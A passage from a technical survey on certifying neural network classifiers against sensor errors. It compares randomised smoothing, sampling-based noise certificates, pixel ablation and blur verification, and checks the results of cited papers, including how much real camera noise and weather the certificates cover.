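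Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. A real network's vote often withstands perturbations larger than the certified radius, because its decision boundary is rarely the worst possible one. They searched for perturbations that changed the vote on ImageNet pictures and found them for 17% of pictures within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice the radius.

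The certified radius has the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, with μ = 1 − pA. Their estimate applies to the network itself and assumes a flat decision boundary. The smoothing certificate needs no such assumption, but it applies only to the vote. The base classifier may still change its answer after a much smaller perturbation, so a system that runs it only once per image cannot rely on the certificate.

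### How the number of votes limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that every noisy copy would be classified as A. If all n votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90% agree |
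|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Large samples therefore matter most when the vote is nearly unanimous. At 90% agreement, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 copies adds only about 0.04 to the radius.

### The vote as a test of sensor noise

The bound on pA is useful even without a radius, because it limits, with known confidence, how often the base classifier would give a different answer under Gaussian noise of size σ. After 100,000 unanimous votes, we can be 99.9% confident that at most about one noisy copy in 14,500 would get a different class. An engineer worried about random noise rather than the worst case may need only this bound. Unlike the radius, it applies to a system that runs the base classifier once per image.

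However, the noise in these tests is usually much stronger than a sensor's. A σ of 64 grey levels is 14 times the noise of the dim pixel in the earlier camera example. Stability under strong noise does not prove stability under weak noise, because the two tests use entirely different inputs. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the strong noise has a length of about 97, while noise at the dim pixel's level has a length of about 7. The developer therefore has to repeat the test with σ set to the sensor's own noise. At 4.6 grey levels, 100,000 unanimous votes would give the same bound on pA, but a worst-case radius of only 0.07.

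The test also adds independent noise to each value, unlike the stripes and blotches that real cameras produce. (Other kinds of random change can replace the Gaussian noise to cover missing values, motion or several sensors.)

### From 49% to 71% on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images usually fails under strong noise. They certified 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each, and reported the best σ for each radius.

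| Radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

In 2019, no other method could certify full-size ImageNet pictures. The table also shows the main trade-off, which is that a larger σ makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the picture. Accuracy falls less for high-resolution pictures, because they remain recognisable under stronger noise per pixel.

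A denoiser placed before the classifier recovers some of the lost accuracy. The two networks together act as the base classifier, so the proof does not change. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined an existing classifier with an existing diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. This combination reached a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

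Later work has tried to avoid using a single σ for all pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) trains a second network to choose σ for each picture. The chosen σ has to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the method smooths this network as well and uses the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. The paper compares the method on ImageNet with diffusion denoising at a fixed σ and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies σ. All three methods used 10,000 noisy copies for each vote.

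| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper emphasises that its method beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the older method with σ = 0.5 beats both in that range. The older method certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0 because 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 here. Choosing σ for each picture is therefore worthwhile mainly when a system needs both small and large radii. A developer who knows the largest sensor error can use the single σ that works best for it.

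Another approach is to train the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful mistakes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), this raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. For ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method beat all leading methods except those that use diffusion models, which are slower.

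Smoothing also certifies far more ImageNet pictures than networks with limited sensitivity. At a radius of 1, diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, more than twice as many as the denoiser and classifier combined. But it needs only one run per picture, and its certificate has no sampling error.

### Confidence and abstention

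The radius in a certificate issued at 99.9% confidence has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large. At 30 images a second, that would allow one false certificate about every 33 seconds. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance unacceptable in security-critical applications, and add that greater confidence requires many more noisy copies.

The objection that a smoothing certificate holds only with high probability is weaker than it looks, because that probability can be raised with little loss of radius. Lowering the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius for 100,000 votes from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and three times as many votes would restore it. At 30 images a second, an error rate of one in a billion amounts to one error in just over a year of continuous operation. A false certificate also does no harm unless the perturbation is large enough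 and in a direction that changes the prediction. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) showed that rounding errors can also make a certificate false, and more votes do not help against these.

A more practical problem is that the system has to abstain when the vote is too close. This is true even if it needs only the winning class and no radius, which takes fewer copies. With 100 copies and two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes for 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

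A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The winning class stays the same, but the program abstains because it cannot identify the winner with enough confidence. A faulty sensor could therefore cause long runs of abstentions without ever changing the winning class, so the system needs a safe fallback for when the program abstains.

### Reducing the number of runs

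Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. Denoising adds to this time. In one comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, smoothing with a diffusion model took about 8.5 times as long as plain smoothing.

The simplest way to use fewer noisy copies is to accept a smaller radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies typically reduces the radius by only about 20%, at the same confidence. The paper's formula also predicts how much the radius could still grow with more copies, so a program can stop early if the required radius is out of reach.

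Certification can take even less computation if it only has to show that the radius exceeds the sensor's largest error. For an error of 0.2 and σ = 0.25, pA has to be above 0.79, and 30 unanimous votes are enough to show this with 99.9% confidence. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* tests for a fixed radius in stages and uses more copies only for difficult pictures, which reduced the average certification time by a factor of up to 55. This test doesn't show how much larger the radius might be, and difficult pictures still take a long time.

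Other methods replace most or all of the votes with a prediction. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the vote shares from the clean picture in one run. It uses a separate set of pictures to measure how much the network overestimates the winner's share, and subtracts a fixed amount from every prediction to compensate. On four data sets, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. Preparing the network takes a lot of computation, but the savings make up for this after at most about 100,000 pictures, or less than an hour of video at 30 images a second.

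However, the guarantee is much weaker. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 25% for both their method and ordinary smoothing. Their guarantee also holds only on average over pictures similar to those used for the correction. A vehicle most needs a certificate in conditions such as fog or a worn lens, which can make new pictures different enough to invalidate the guarantee.

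*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the certification step to one run in a different way. It sets a threshold for a quick test so that, on average, the test approves a flipped answer for at most 5% of inputs. Choosing the class still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of pictures, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. Using the full method when the quick test doesn't approve a picture raises the share to 72%, but takes 829 runs on average. Because the 5% is an average, most of the wrong approvals could occur in one class or at night.

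*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by treating the network as approximately linear near the input and calculating the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. The paper calls its certificates statistically sound, but they presumably depend on how well the linear approximation fits the network.

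### Answers within milliseconds

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Cohen and colleagues needed about 1.1 milliseconds per noisy copy, so their graphics card could process about 30 copies in that time. Processing all 100,000 copies before the next image would take about 3,300 such cards. Newer hardware is faster, but larger models offset much of the gain. Sun and colleagues used diffusion denoising on a more recent card and needed 14 seconds for 10,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 image, or 1.4 milliseconds per copy.

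Thirty copies are enough for a radius of about 0.2 at σ = 0.25, provided that the system has already chosen the class to test and every vote is for that class. A single vote for another class lowers the radius to about 0.15. Classifying thirty copies would use all of the time available for the image and leave none for planning or braking. A vehicle could run the vote less often, for example on every tenth image, but the certificate would then arrive a third of a second late and would not cover the images in between.

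Full smoothing is more practical where a decision can wait, as when a doctor examines a scan. It is also useful during development. According to Park and colleagues, certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures by the original method takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card, but a developer can divide the work among many machines. Seferis and colleagues point out that the developer has to repeat it after every network update.

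## Certificates for random noise, lost data and other sensor faults

Most of the certificates described so far cover a ball or a cube of perturbations around the input. Few sensor faults have that shape. A brightness error shifts every pixel value by the same amount, a lost packet changes a few hundred pixels completely, and random noise is rarely large but has no upper limit. A certificate can cover a much larger fault if it includes only the perturbations that the fault can produce.

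| Fault | Set of perturbations | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | every perturbation, weighted by its probability | upper limit on the probability of a flip |
| Bounded calibration error | each reading within its tolerance | verifier |
| Dead pixels or lost packets | a limited number of values, changed by any amount | randomised ablation |
| Blur | one to four parameters, such as strength and spread | verifier with a blur layer before the network |
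| Brightness change | one parameter, the size of the shift | a run of the network for every possible shift |
| Camera motion | up to six parameters (three directions, three angles) | geometric verification, or smoothing over the motion |
| Several sensors failing together | a limit for each sensor, or a limited number of faulty sensors | smoothing with separate noise levels, or ablation of whole sensors |

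A verifier can handle calibration errors by using each sensor's tolerance as the range of its reading, as in the warehouse robot example. The other faults need different methods.

### Estimating the probability of a flip

Because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, a proof can rarely rule out a change in the model's answer. A probabilistic certificate instead guarantees that noise from a stated distribution changes the answer with probability at most p.

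Anderson and Sojoudi's method in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* draws N noisy copies of an input and runs the network on each. For every copy, it subtracts the score of one rival class from the score of the correct class. If the smallest difference is not negative, and

N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/α) + 1)

then the method certifies that the noise makes this rival win with a probability of at most p. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most α. For p = 0.001 and α = one in 100,000, the method needs 25,026 copies, but for p = 0.25 it needs only 101.

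A set of 11,508 copies that all keep their class gives the same guarantee as the 25,026, according to the calculation for a unanimous vote in randomised smoothing.

The method works for any network and any noise distribution, but the developer must know that distribution or be able to sample from it. Recorded frames could replace simulated noise. A camera pointed at a still scene records 25,026 frames in 14 minutes, and these include the long tails and stripes of its real noise. But the frames must be independent, and a dead pixel or a constant bias is the same in all of them.

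Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN, a 2019 method that bounds the margin above and below with linear functions and then bounds the probability that the margin becomes negative. The table gives the largest ℓ∞ radius certified for handwritten digits at p = 0.001, averaged over ten images, with noise distributed uniformly within the radius.

| Hidden layers | Worst-case certificate | PROVEN | Sampling |
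|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 |

For the deepest network, sampling certified a radius 44 times as large as PROVEN's. The loose linear bounds explain most of this gap, since the factor was only about 1.6 for linear classifiers, where these bounds are exact. The comparison also favours sampling because the sampling result has a small chance of being false, while PROVEN's is a proof, and because the researchers tested only one randomly chosen rival class per image. A program could check all rivals on the same copies by using the highest rival score.

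*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020), by the same researchers, extends the method to networks that output numbers, such as a distance or a steering angle. The extended method fits a region around the sampled outputs and checks that the whole region is safe. In one example, 291 samples were enough to show with 99.999% confidence that the region contained at least 90% of outputs. In another, every output was safe, but the smallest circle around the samples extended beyond the safety limit, so fitting that circle first and checking it afterwards failed to establish safety. The extended method succeeded because it takes the limit into account when choosing the region.

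Newer work has tightened the approach that PROVEN introduced. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) certifies, without sampling, a network that checks statistical risk models. Its basic version uses the fact that a linear function of Gaussian noise is Gaussian, and allows each bound inside the network a deviation of 4.47 standard deviations. The chance that any of the 3,200 units exceeds its limits is then at most 2.5%, and the final bound may fail in another 2.5% of cases. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, the total of 5% would permit more than one flip per second, though it may be acceptable in statistics.

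In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure robustness over a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs, with σ stated as a fraction of each input's own standard deviation, and calculate the network's mean squared error. They repeat this many times and report the level that the error stays below with 95% probability. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the predicted class probabilities.

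With noise on every numeric input, this error level reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15 for a handwritten digit classifier and at σ = 0.30 for a breast cancer classifier. For a heart disease classifier, it was still slightly less than double at σ = 1. But that classifier's noise-free error was nearly eight times the digit classifier's, so doubling it would take a larger absolute increase.

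Levene and Harris also rank the networks by the shape of their error curves, after scaling all curves to the same height. This ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths first, even though its error doubled at σ = 0.05, the lowest level for any network. The doubling point is therefore more useful to an engineer than the ranking. Neither measure gives an upper limit on the chance of a flip for an individual input, because both are based on average error, which can hide a few very fragile inputs.

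### Random noise in networks with limited sensitivity

Sampling cannot realistically prove that flips are extremely rare. Showing that their probability is below one in 72 billion, with the same α as before, would take about 830 billion copies that all get the same prediction, or 26 years at a millisecond per copy. If the network's Lipschitz constant is known, a formula can bound this probability with far fewer runs.

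The formula relies on the Gaussian concentration inequality, also called the Tsirelson–Ibragimov–Sudakov inequality (1976). Suppose a function g has a Lipschitz constant K in the ℓ2 norm and its inputs have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The inequality states that g falls short of its mean by t or more with a probability of at most

exp(−t²/(2K²σ²))

The number of inputs does not appear in this limit. The calculation below applies this textbook result to the margin, using illustrative figures rather than results from a study.

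If the list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin has a constant of at most √2, as in the earlier rule for the certified radius. Let m be the mean margin of class A under noise, that is, the average of A's score minus the highest other score. A flip requires the margin to fall from m to zero, so t = m and K = √2, which gives

flip probability ≤ exp(−m²/(4σ²))

For m = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the exponent is −25 and the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 72 billion. At 30 images a second, with fresh noise in each, that is at most one flip every 76 years on average. The worst-case radius for a margin of 0.1 is 0.07, and the length of this noise is about eight times that radius in a 32 × 32 colour image and 55 times in a 224 × 224 one. The certificate for random noise is therefore useful at noise levels where a worst-case certificate gives no guarantee.

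The limit rises steeply as the margin shrinks. It is 0.2% for a mean margin of 0.05 and 11% for 0.03.

The mean margin m is not the margin of the clean image, so the developer has to estimate it from noisy copies. The same inequality gives the uncertainty of that estimate. With n copies, the true mean is lower than the observed average by more than

2σ√(ln(1/α)/n)

with a probability of at most α. For 100 copies and α = one in a billion, this amounts to 0.009, so an observed average of 0.11 is enough to establish that m is at least 0.1. In a moving car, however, the scene changes before the camera has taken 100 pictures of it, and adding noise to a picture that is already noisy does not give the mean around the ideal picture. The calculation is therefore easier to use on test images than on the road.

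The result depends on the noise being Gaussian. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines a similar bound based on Markov's inequality, which uses only an average, and finds that it adds nothing, because whenever the bound is below 1, the ordinary Lipschitz certificate already rules out a flip. For quantities within a known range, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, but guaranteeing an individual answer this way requires sampling noise while the model is in use.

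The certificate is weaker when the errors are correlated, because the formula must then use the variance of the noise in the direction where it is largest instead of σ². Throughout the table, m is 0.1 and the noise of each value is 0.01.

| Noise | Largest variance in any direction | Limit on the flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | σ² | 1 in 72 billion |
| Correlation of 0.25 with each of four neighbours | 2σ² | 1 in 270,000 |
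| The same error along each row of 32 values | 32σ² | 46% |

Even mild correlation between neighbouring pixels raises the upper limit on the flip probability by a factor of about 270,000, and pure row noise makes the certificate almost meaningless. The real probability may be much lower if the network is insensitive to stripes. But a developer who measures only the noise of individual pixels and assumes their errors are independent could claim a safety level that the camera does not provide.

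### Dead pixels and lost packets

Randomised ablation is a form of smoothing that removes pixels instead of adding noise. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of an image's d pixels at random, mark the rest as missing and classify the result with a base classifier. They repeat this with many random selections and take a vote.

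An altered pixel can change a vote only if it is among the k pixels kept. If ρ pixels are altered, the share of selections that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The share of votes for any class can change by at most Δ. A class that has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes therefore keeps its majority.

A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 1,024 pixels. With k = 75, a given pixel is missing from about 93% of selections, and five given pixels are all missing from about 68%. Changing those five pixels can therefore shift a class's share of the votes by about 0.32, so the winner needs a share of more than 0.82 to be certified. The certificate holds whether the five pixels are dead, saturated or slightly wrong, because the proof assumes that every selection containing any of them votes against the winner.

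The base classifier has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi encode each brightness value s as the pair (s, 1 − s). Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0) and a missing value becomes (0, 0).

| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy without ablation | Accuracy with ablation | Median certified number of altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
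| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The median counts misclassified pictures as failures, so at least half of the ImageNet pictures were correctly classified and certified against changes to 16 pixels. The certificates hold with 95% confidence and take 11,000 runs of the network per picture. Keeping more pixels improves accuracy but makes it more likely that a selection includes an altered one. Keeping 150 pixels instead of 75 raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 85.2% but lowers the median certificate from 7 pixels to 4.

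The certificate can cover a few dead pixels but not a lost packet, which removes 500 pixels from an uncompressed picture. If the classifier keeps 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, almost every selection contains at least one of those 500. Δ falls below one half only if the classifier keeps 69 pixels or fewer, which is probably too few to recognise most objects.

Keeping a band of neighbouring rows would suit this fault better, because the pixels in a packet are next to each other. The 500 lost pixels touch at most four rows of a 224 × 224 picture. If each vote used a band of 20 rows, wrapping from the bottom of the picture to the top where necessary, only 23 of the 224 bands would overlap the damage. The vote could then shift by only about 10%, though the classifier would have to recognise objects from such narrow bands.

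The same argument applies to whole sensors. Suppose an industrial plant has ten sensors, and a classifier uses three of them at a time. There are only 120 combinations, so the program can run them all, which leaves no sampling error. One faulty sensor affects 36 combinations. If a class wins at least 97 of the 120 votes, it still has a majority of 61 after losing all 36, however wrong the sensor is. This covers a stuck or drifting sensor, and the system doesn't have to identify it. If two sensors are faulty, 64 combinations include at least one of them. That is more than half, so the classifier would have to use only two sensors at a time, and a class would then need at least 40 of the 45 votes.

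### Blur, brightness and camera motion

Changing the brightness of a picture alters every pixel, so the perturbation has a large ℓ2 norm, but a single number, the size of the shift, determines all of it. If pixel values are whole numbers, a shift of up to 20 grey levels in either direction produces only 41 different pictures, including the original. Running the network on all 41 shows whether any of these shifts changes its output. If the red, green and blue channels shift separately, as when a colour filter ages, there are 68,921 pictures, which is still feasible to test during development.

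*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) analysed twelve such effects, including several kinds of blur, and showed that the time needed to check them grows only polynomially with image size.

Smoothing can also be applied to the parameter itself, by shifting the brightness of each copy by a random amount instead of adding noise to every pixel. With a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and a lower bound of 90% on the winner's share, the Gaussian smoothing formula gives a radius of about 26 grey levels for the shift. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a shift of this size has an ℓ2 norm of about 1,400 grey levels, roughly 40 times the radius of 36 that Hu and colleagues used. The proof holds only if two shifts in a row have the same effect as one larger shift. This fails once pixels become fully black or white.

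Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If Bx is the fully blurred version of a picture x, partial blur of strength s gives

x + s(Bx − x)

where s runs from 0 (no blur) to 1. This is a linear function of s, so a layer that computes it can go in front of the network. The verifier then has to consider a range for s rather than a separate range for every pixel.

Suppose a row of pixels has the value 0.2 except for one bright pixel of 0.8, and blur of strength s moves each pixel a fraction s of the way towards the average of itself and its two neighbours. The bright pixel falls to 0.8 − 0.4s and the pixel next to it rises to 0.2 + 0.2s. If the network detects a line when the difference between them exceeds 0.2, its margin above that threshold is 0.4 − 0.6s, so the answer is stable for any s below 0.67. A verifier that used only the fact that each pixel could change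 by up to 0.4s would have to allow for a margin as low as 0.4 − 0.8s, and could certify only strengths below 0.5. In a picture with thousands of pixels, the gap between these two limits is much greater.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) noted that a complete verifier can handle blur if the set of blurred pictures consists of flat-sided pieces. Brückner and Lomuscio later put this into practice in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, using a linear layer for camera shake, blur or sharpening. They also split the range of blur strength into smaller parts to tighten the bounds. They report that their method certified pictures on several standard benchmarks where the comparison method certified none.

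*veriFIRE* (2026) is an industrial example that studies a wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur with four parameters: two for the target's position, one for the blur's spread and one for the target's intensity. Because verifiers cannot easily handle the formula, *veriFIRE* trains a small network to imitate it and places that network in front of the detector. The paper treats the imitation error as negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The proof still applies only to the imitation, and extending it to the manufacturer's formula would require a proven limit on the difference between the two.

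Camera motion is harder to describe. Rotating a 224 × 224 picture by one degree moves the pixels in the middle of each edge by about two positions, and pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses these changes between piecewise linear bounds. If the camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the set of possible pictures also depends on the distance to each object in the scene.

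Real faults often occur together, for example when a camera with a dirty lens also produces noise. According to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, earlier verifiers handled spatial distortion and independent pixel noise separately. The paper's method, VeriDou, combines them in one set of perturbations. Separate certificates for blur and noise don't guarantee robustness to both at once, because blur can reduce the margin until a small amount of noise changes the model's answer.

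### Camera and lidar together

In *COMMIT* (2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues presented what they describe as the first certificates for detectors that combine camera and lidar data. For each object, such a detector outputs a confidence and the coordinates of a box around it. The method adds Gaussian noise to both inputs, with a separate σ for each sensor, and uses the median of each output.

If a perturbation has length a in the picture and b in the lidar data, the new median cannot be lower than the original outputs' percentile

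Φ(−√(a²/σ₁² + b²/σ₂²))

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels of the camera and the lidar, and Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. For a = b = 0.1 and σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.25, this is the 29th percentile. If the detector's confidence is above 0.8 for more than 71% of noisy copies, the median therefore stays above 0.8 after the perturbation, apart from sampling error.

Huang and colleagues certified detection of a car ahead while it turned by up to 30° in either direction or stood at any distance from 10 to 15 metres. These changes are too large for a single certificate, so the team divided the turn into 600 steps of 0.1° and ran 1,000 noisy copies of the inputs for each step. The method assumes that no angle within a step changes the inputs more than the angles at its ends do. They tested this assumption but did not prove it.

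The evaluation covered five detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. All five found the car in every scene without the changes. The table shows the share of scenes with a certificate. The first figure is for a confidence of at least 0.8, and the second is for a box that overlaps the true one by at least half (the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together).

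| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 20° | Turn up to 30° | Distance 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 100% / 0% | unclear / 0% | 85% / 0% |

The paper lists the unclear entry as 99.71%, but no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage. The entry is also higher than the 93.55% that the same detector achieved in a search for harmful angles, and a certified share can't exceed the share that survives such a search.

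Huang and colleagues highlight that, for turns of up to 30°, they certified confident detection in all scenes and an accurate box in 53%, but the first figure is for the detector FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. Only CLOCs had certificates of both kinds at 30°, and its confident detection was certified in just half of the scenes. Combining sensors did not always improve the results, because for turns of up to 20° the lidar detector had more certificates for an accurate box than any combined detector.

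Smoothing helped in some cases and hurt in others. Without it, CLOCs detected the car confidently in every scene at the worst angle up to 20°, but in only 3% of scenes at the worst angle up to 30°. With smoothing, it did so in 50% of scenes for both ranges.

Both sensors work normally in these tests, and only the scene changes. The formula for the median would also cover small errors in the camera and the lidar at the same time, as long as the limits a and b are known. It does not cover the complete loss of one sensor or a camera blinded by glare, because those perturbations are far too large.

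## How much real sensor error certificates cover

Even the noise of a healthy camera is usually outside the set of errors that a certificate covers.

### Camera noise and certified radii

The table compares independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the range, roughly that of the bright pixel in the earlier camera example, with the radii that current methods certify. The ℓ2 size of the noise is the length of the noise vector. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, typically 3.7 standard deviations in the smaller picture and 4.6 in the larger one.

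| Colour picture | Norm and method | Certified radius | Size of the noise | Noise divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | ℓ2, limited sensitivity | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 32 × 32 | ℓ∞, verifier | 2/255 | 9/255 | 5 |
| 32 × 32 | ℓ∞, verifier | 8/255 | 9/255 | 1.2 |
| 224 × 224 | ℓ2, limited sensitivity | 0.14 | 3.9 | 27 |
| 224 × 224 | ℓ2, randomised smoothing | 0.5 to 3 | 3.9 | 8 to 1.3 |
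| 224 × 224 | ℓ∞, for comparison | 8/255 | 12/255 | 1.5 |

Smoothing comes close to covering the noise only at a radius of 3, where Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 12%. The length of the noise varies by only about 0.007 from picture to picture, so practically no noisy picture falls within the ℓ2 radii by chance. Even rounding each value to a whole grey level, which changes it by up to half a level, produces errors with a combined length of 0.44 in a 224 × 224 colour image, about three times the radius of 0.14.

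The answers need not flip, because hardly any of the noise points towards the decision boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% would have to deviate by 14 standard deviations in that direction to reach a flat boundary 0.14 away. Such noise barely affects a smoothed classifier, which already adds noise with σ = 0.25 to each copy of the input. The sensor's noise raises this to √(0.25² + 0.01²) = 0.2502, so the votes stay almost the same when averaged over many frames.

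Evidence for stability under ordinary camera noise must therefore come from tests with the sensor's own noise or from the previous section's limit for random noise.

Worst-case certificates are more useful against errors that follow a pattern, at least under the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ certificate with radius 8/255 covers every combination of stripes, tints and brightness changes that shifts each pixel value by at most eight grey levels. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.14 covers almost none of these, because in a 224 × 224 image it allows a uniform brightness shift of only 0.09 grey levels.

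Worst-case certificates work much better for systems with a few scalar sensors. If each of five sensors has noise with a standard deviation of 1% of its range, the length of the noise vector is typically about 0.02 and exceeds 0.06 only about once in a million readings, so a radius of 0.06 covers nearly all of the noise. The certificate is also less conservative, because the worst direction is only about twice as damaging as a typical one. The engineer can also allow for known limits on bias, for example by letting every reading vary by 5% of its range to cover a calibration error of 2% and noise of three standard deviations. Verifiers can handle such inputs, as they did with the five measurements of ACAS Xu.

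### Certified models in fog and frost

Weather and blur change a picture far more than noise does. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero whenever the classifier was wrong.

The 15 corruptions fall into three groups by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a change varies across the picture. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression are high-frequency because they mainly affect fine detail. Fog, frost, snow, and changes in brightness and contrast affect large areas, so they are low-frequency. Four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion are in between.

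| Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle frequencies | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.363 | 0.256 |

The certificates remain valid, but each radius holds around the degraded picture. A certificate for a foggy frame therefore guarantees that a little extra error will not change the answer, though the fog may already have changed it. The averages fall both when answers become wrong and when the radii of correct answers shrink.

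Sun and colleagues blame the Gaussian noise used to train these networks. Natural pictures have most of their contrast in coarse patterns, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it overwhelms fine detail first. Training with it probably teaches a network to rely on coarse patterns, which fog and frost alter. To check this, the researchers added single wave patterns with an ℓ2 length of 4 to CIFAR-10 pictures. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low- and middle-frequency waves but was high for high-frequency waves. Two more advanced ways of training smoothed classifiers had the same weakness. Networks trained for robustness without certificates stay accurate on low-frequency corruptions, so the difficulty of these corruptions alone doesn't explain the weakness.

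A later benchmark, *CTBENCH* (2024), examined networks trained for deterministic certificates rather than smoothed classifiers. On MNIST-C, a set of degraded handwritten digits, certified training either greatly improved accuracy or clearly reduced it, depending on the corruption. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with stripes. Both kinds of training failed when brightness changed. Results on CIFAR-10-C were consistent with these findings. Brightness was also among the corruptions that smoothed classifiers handled worst, so both ways of certifying share this weakness.

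### Training on corrupted pictures and denoising

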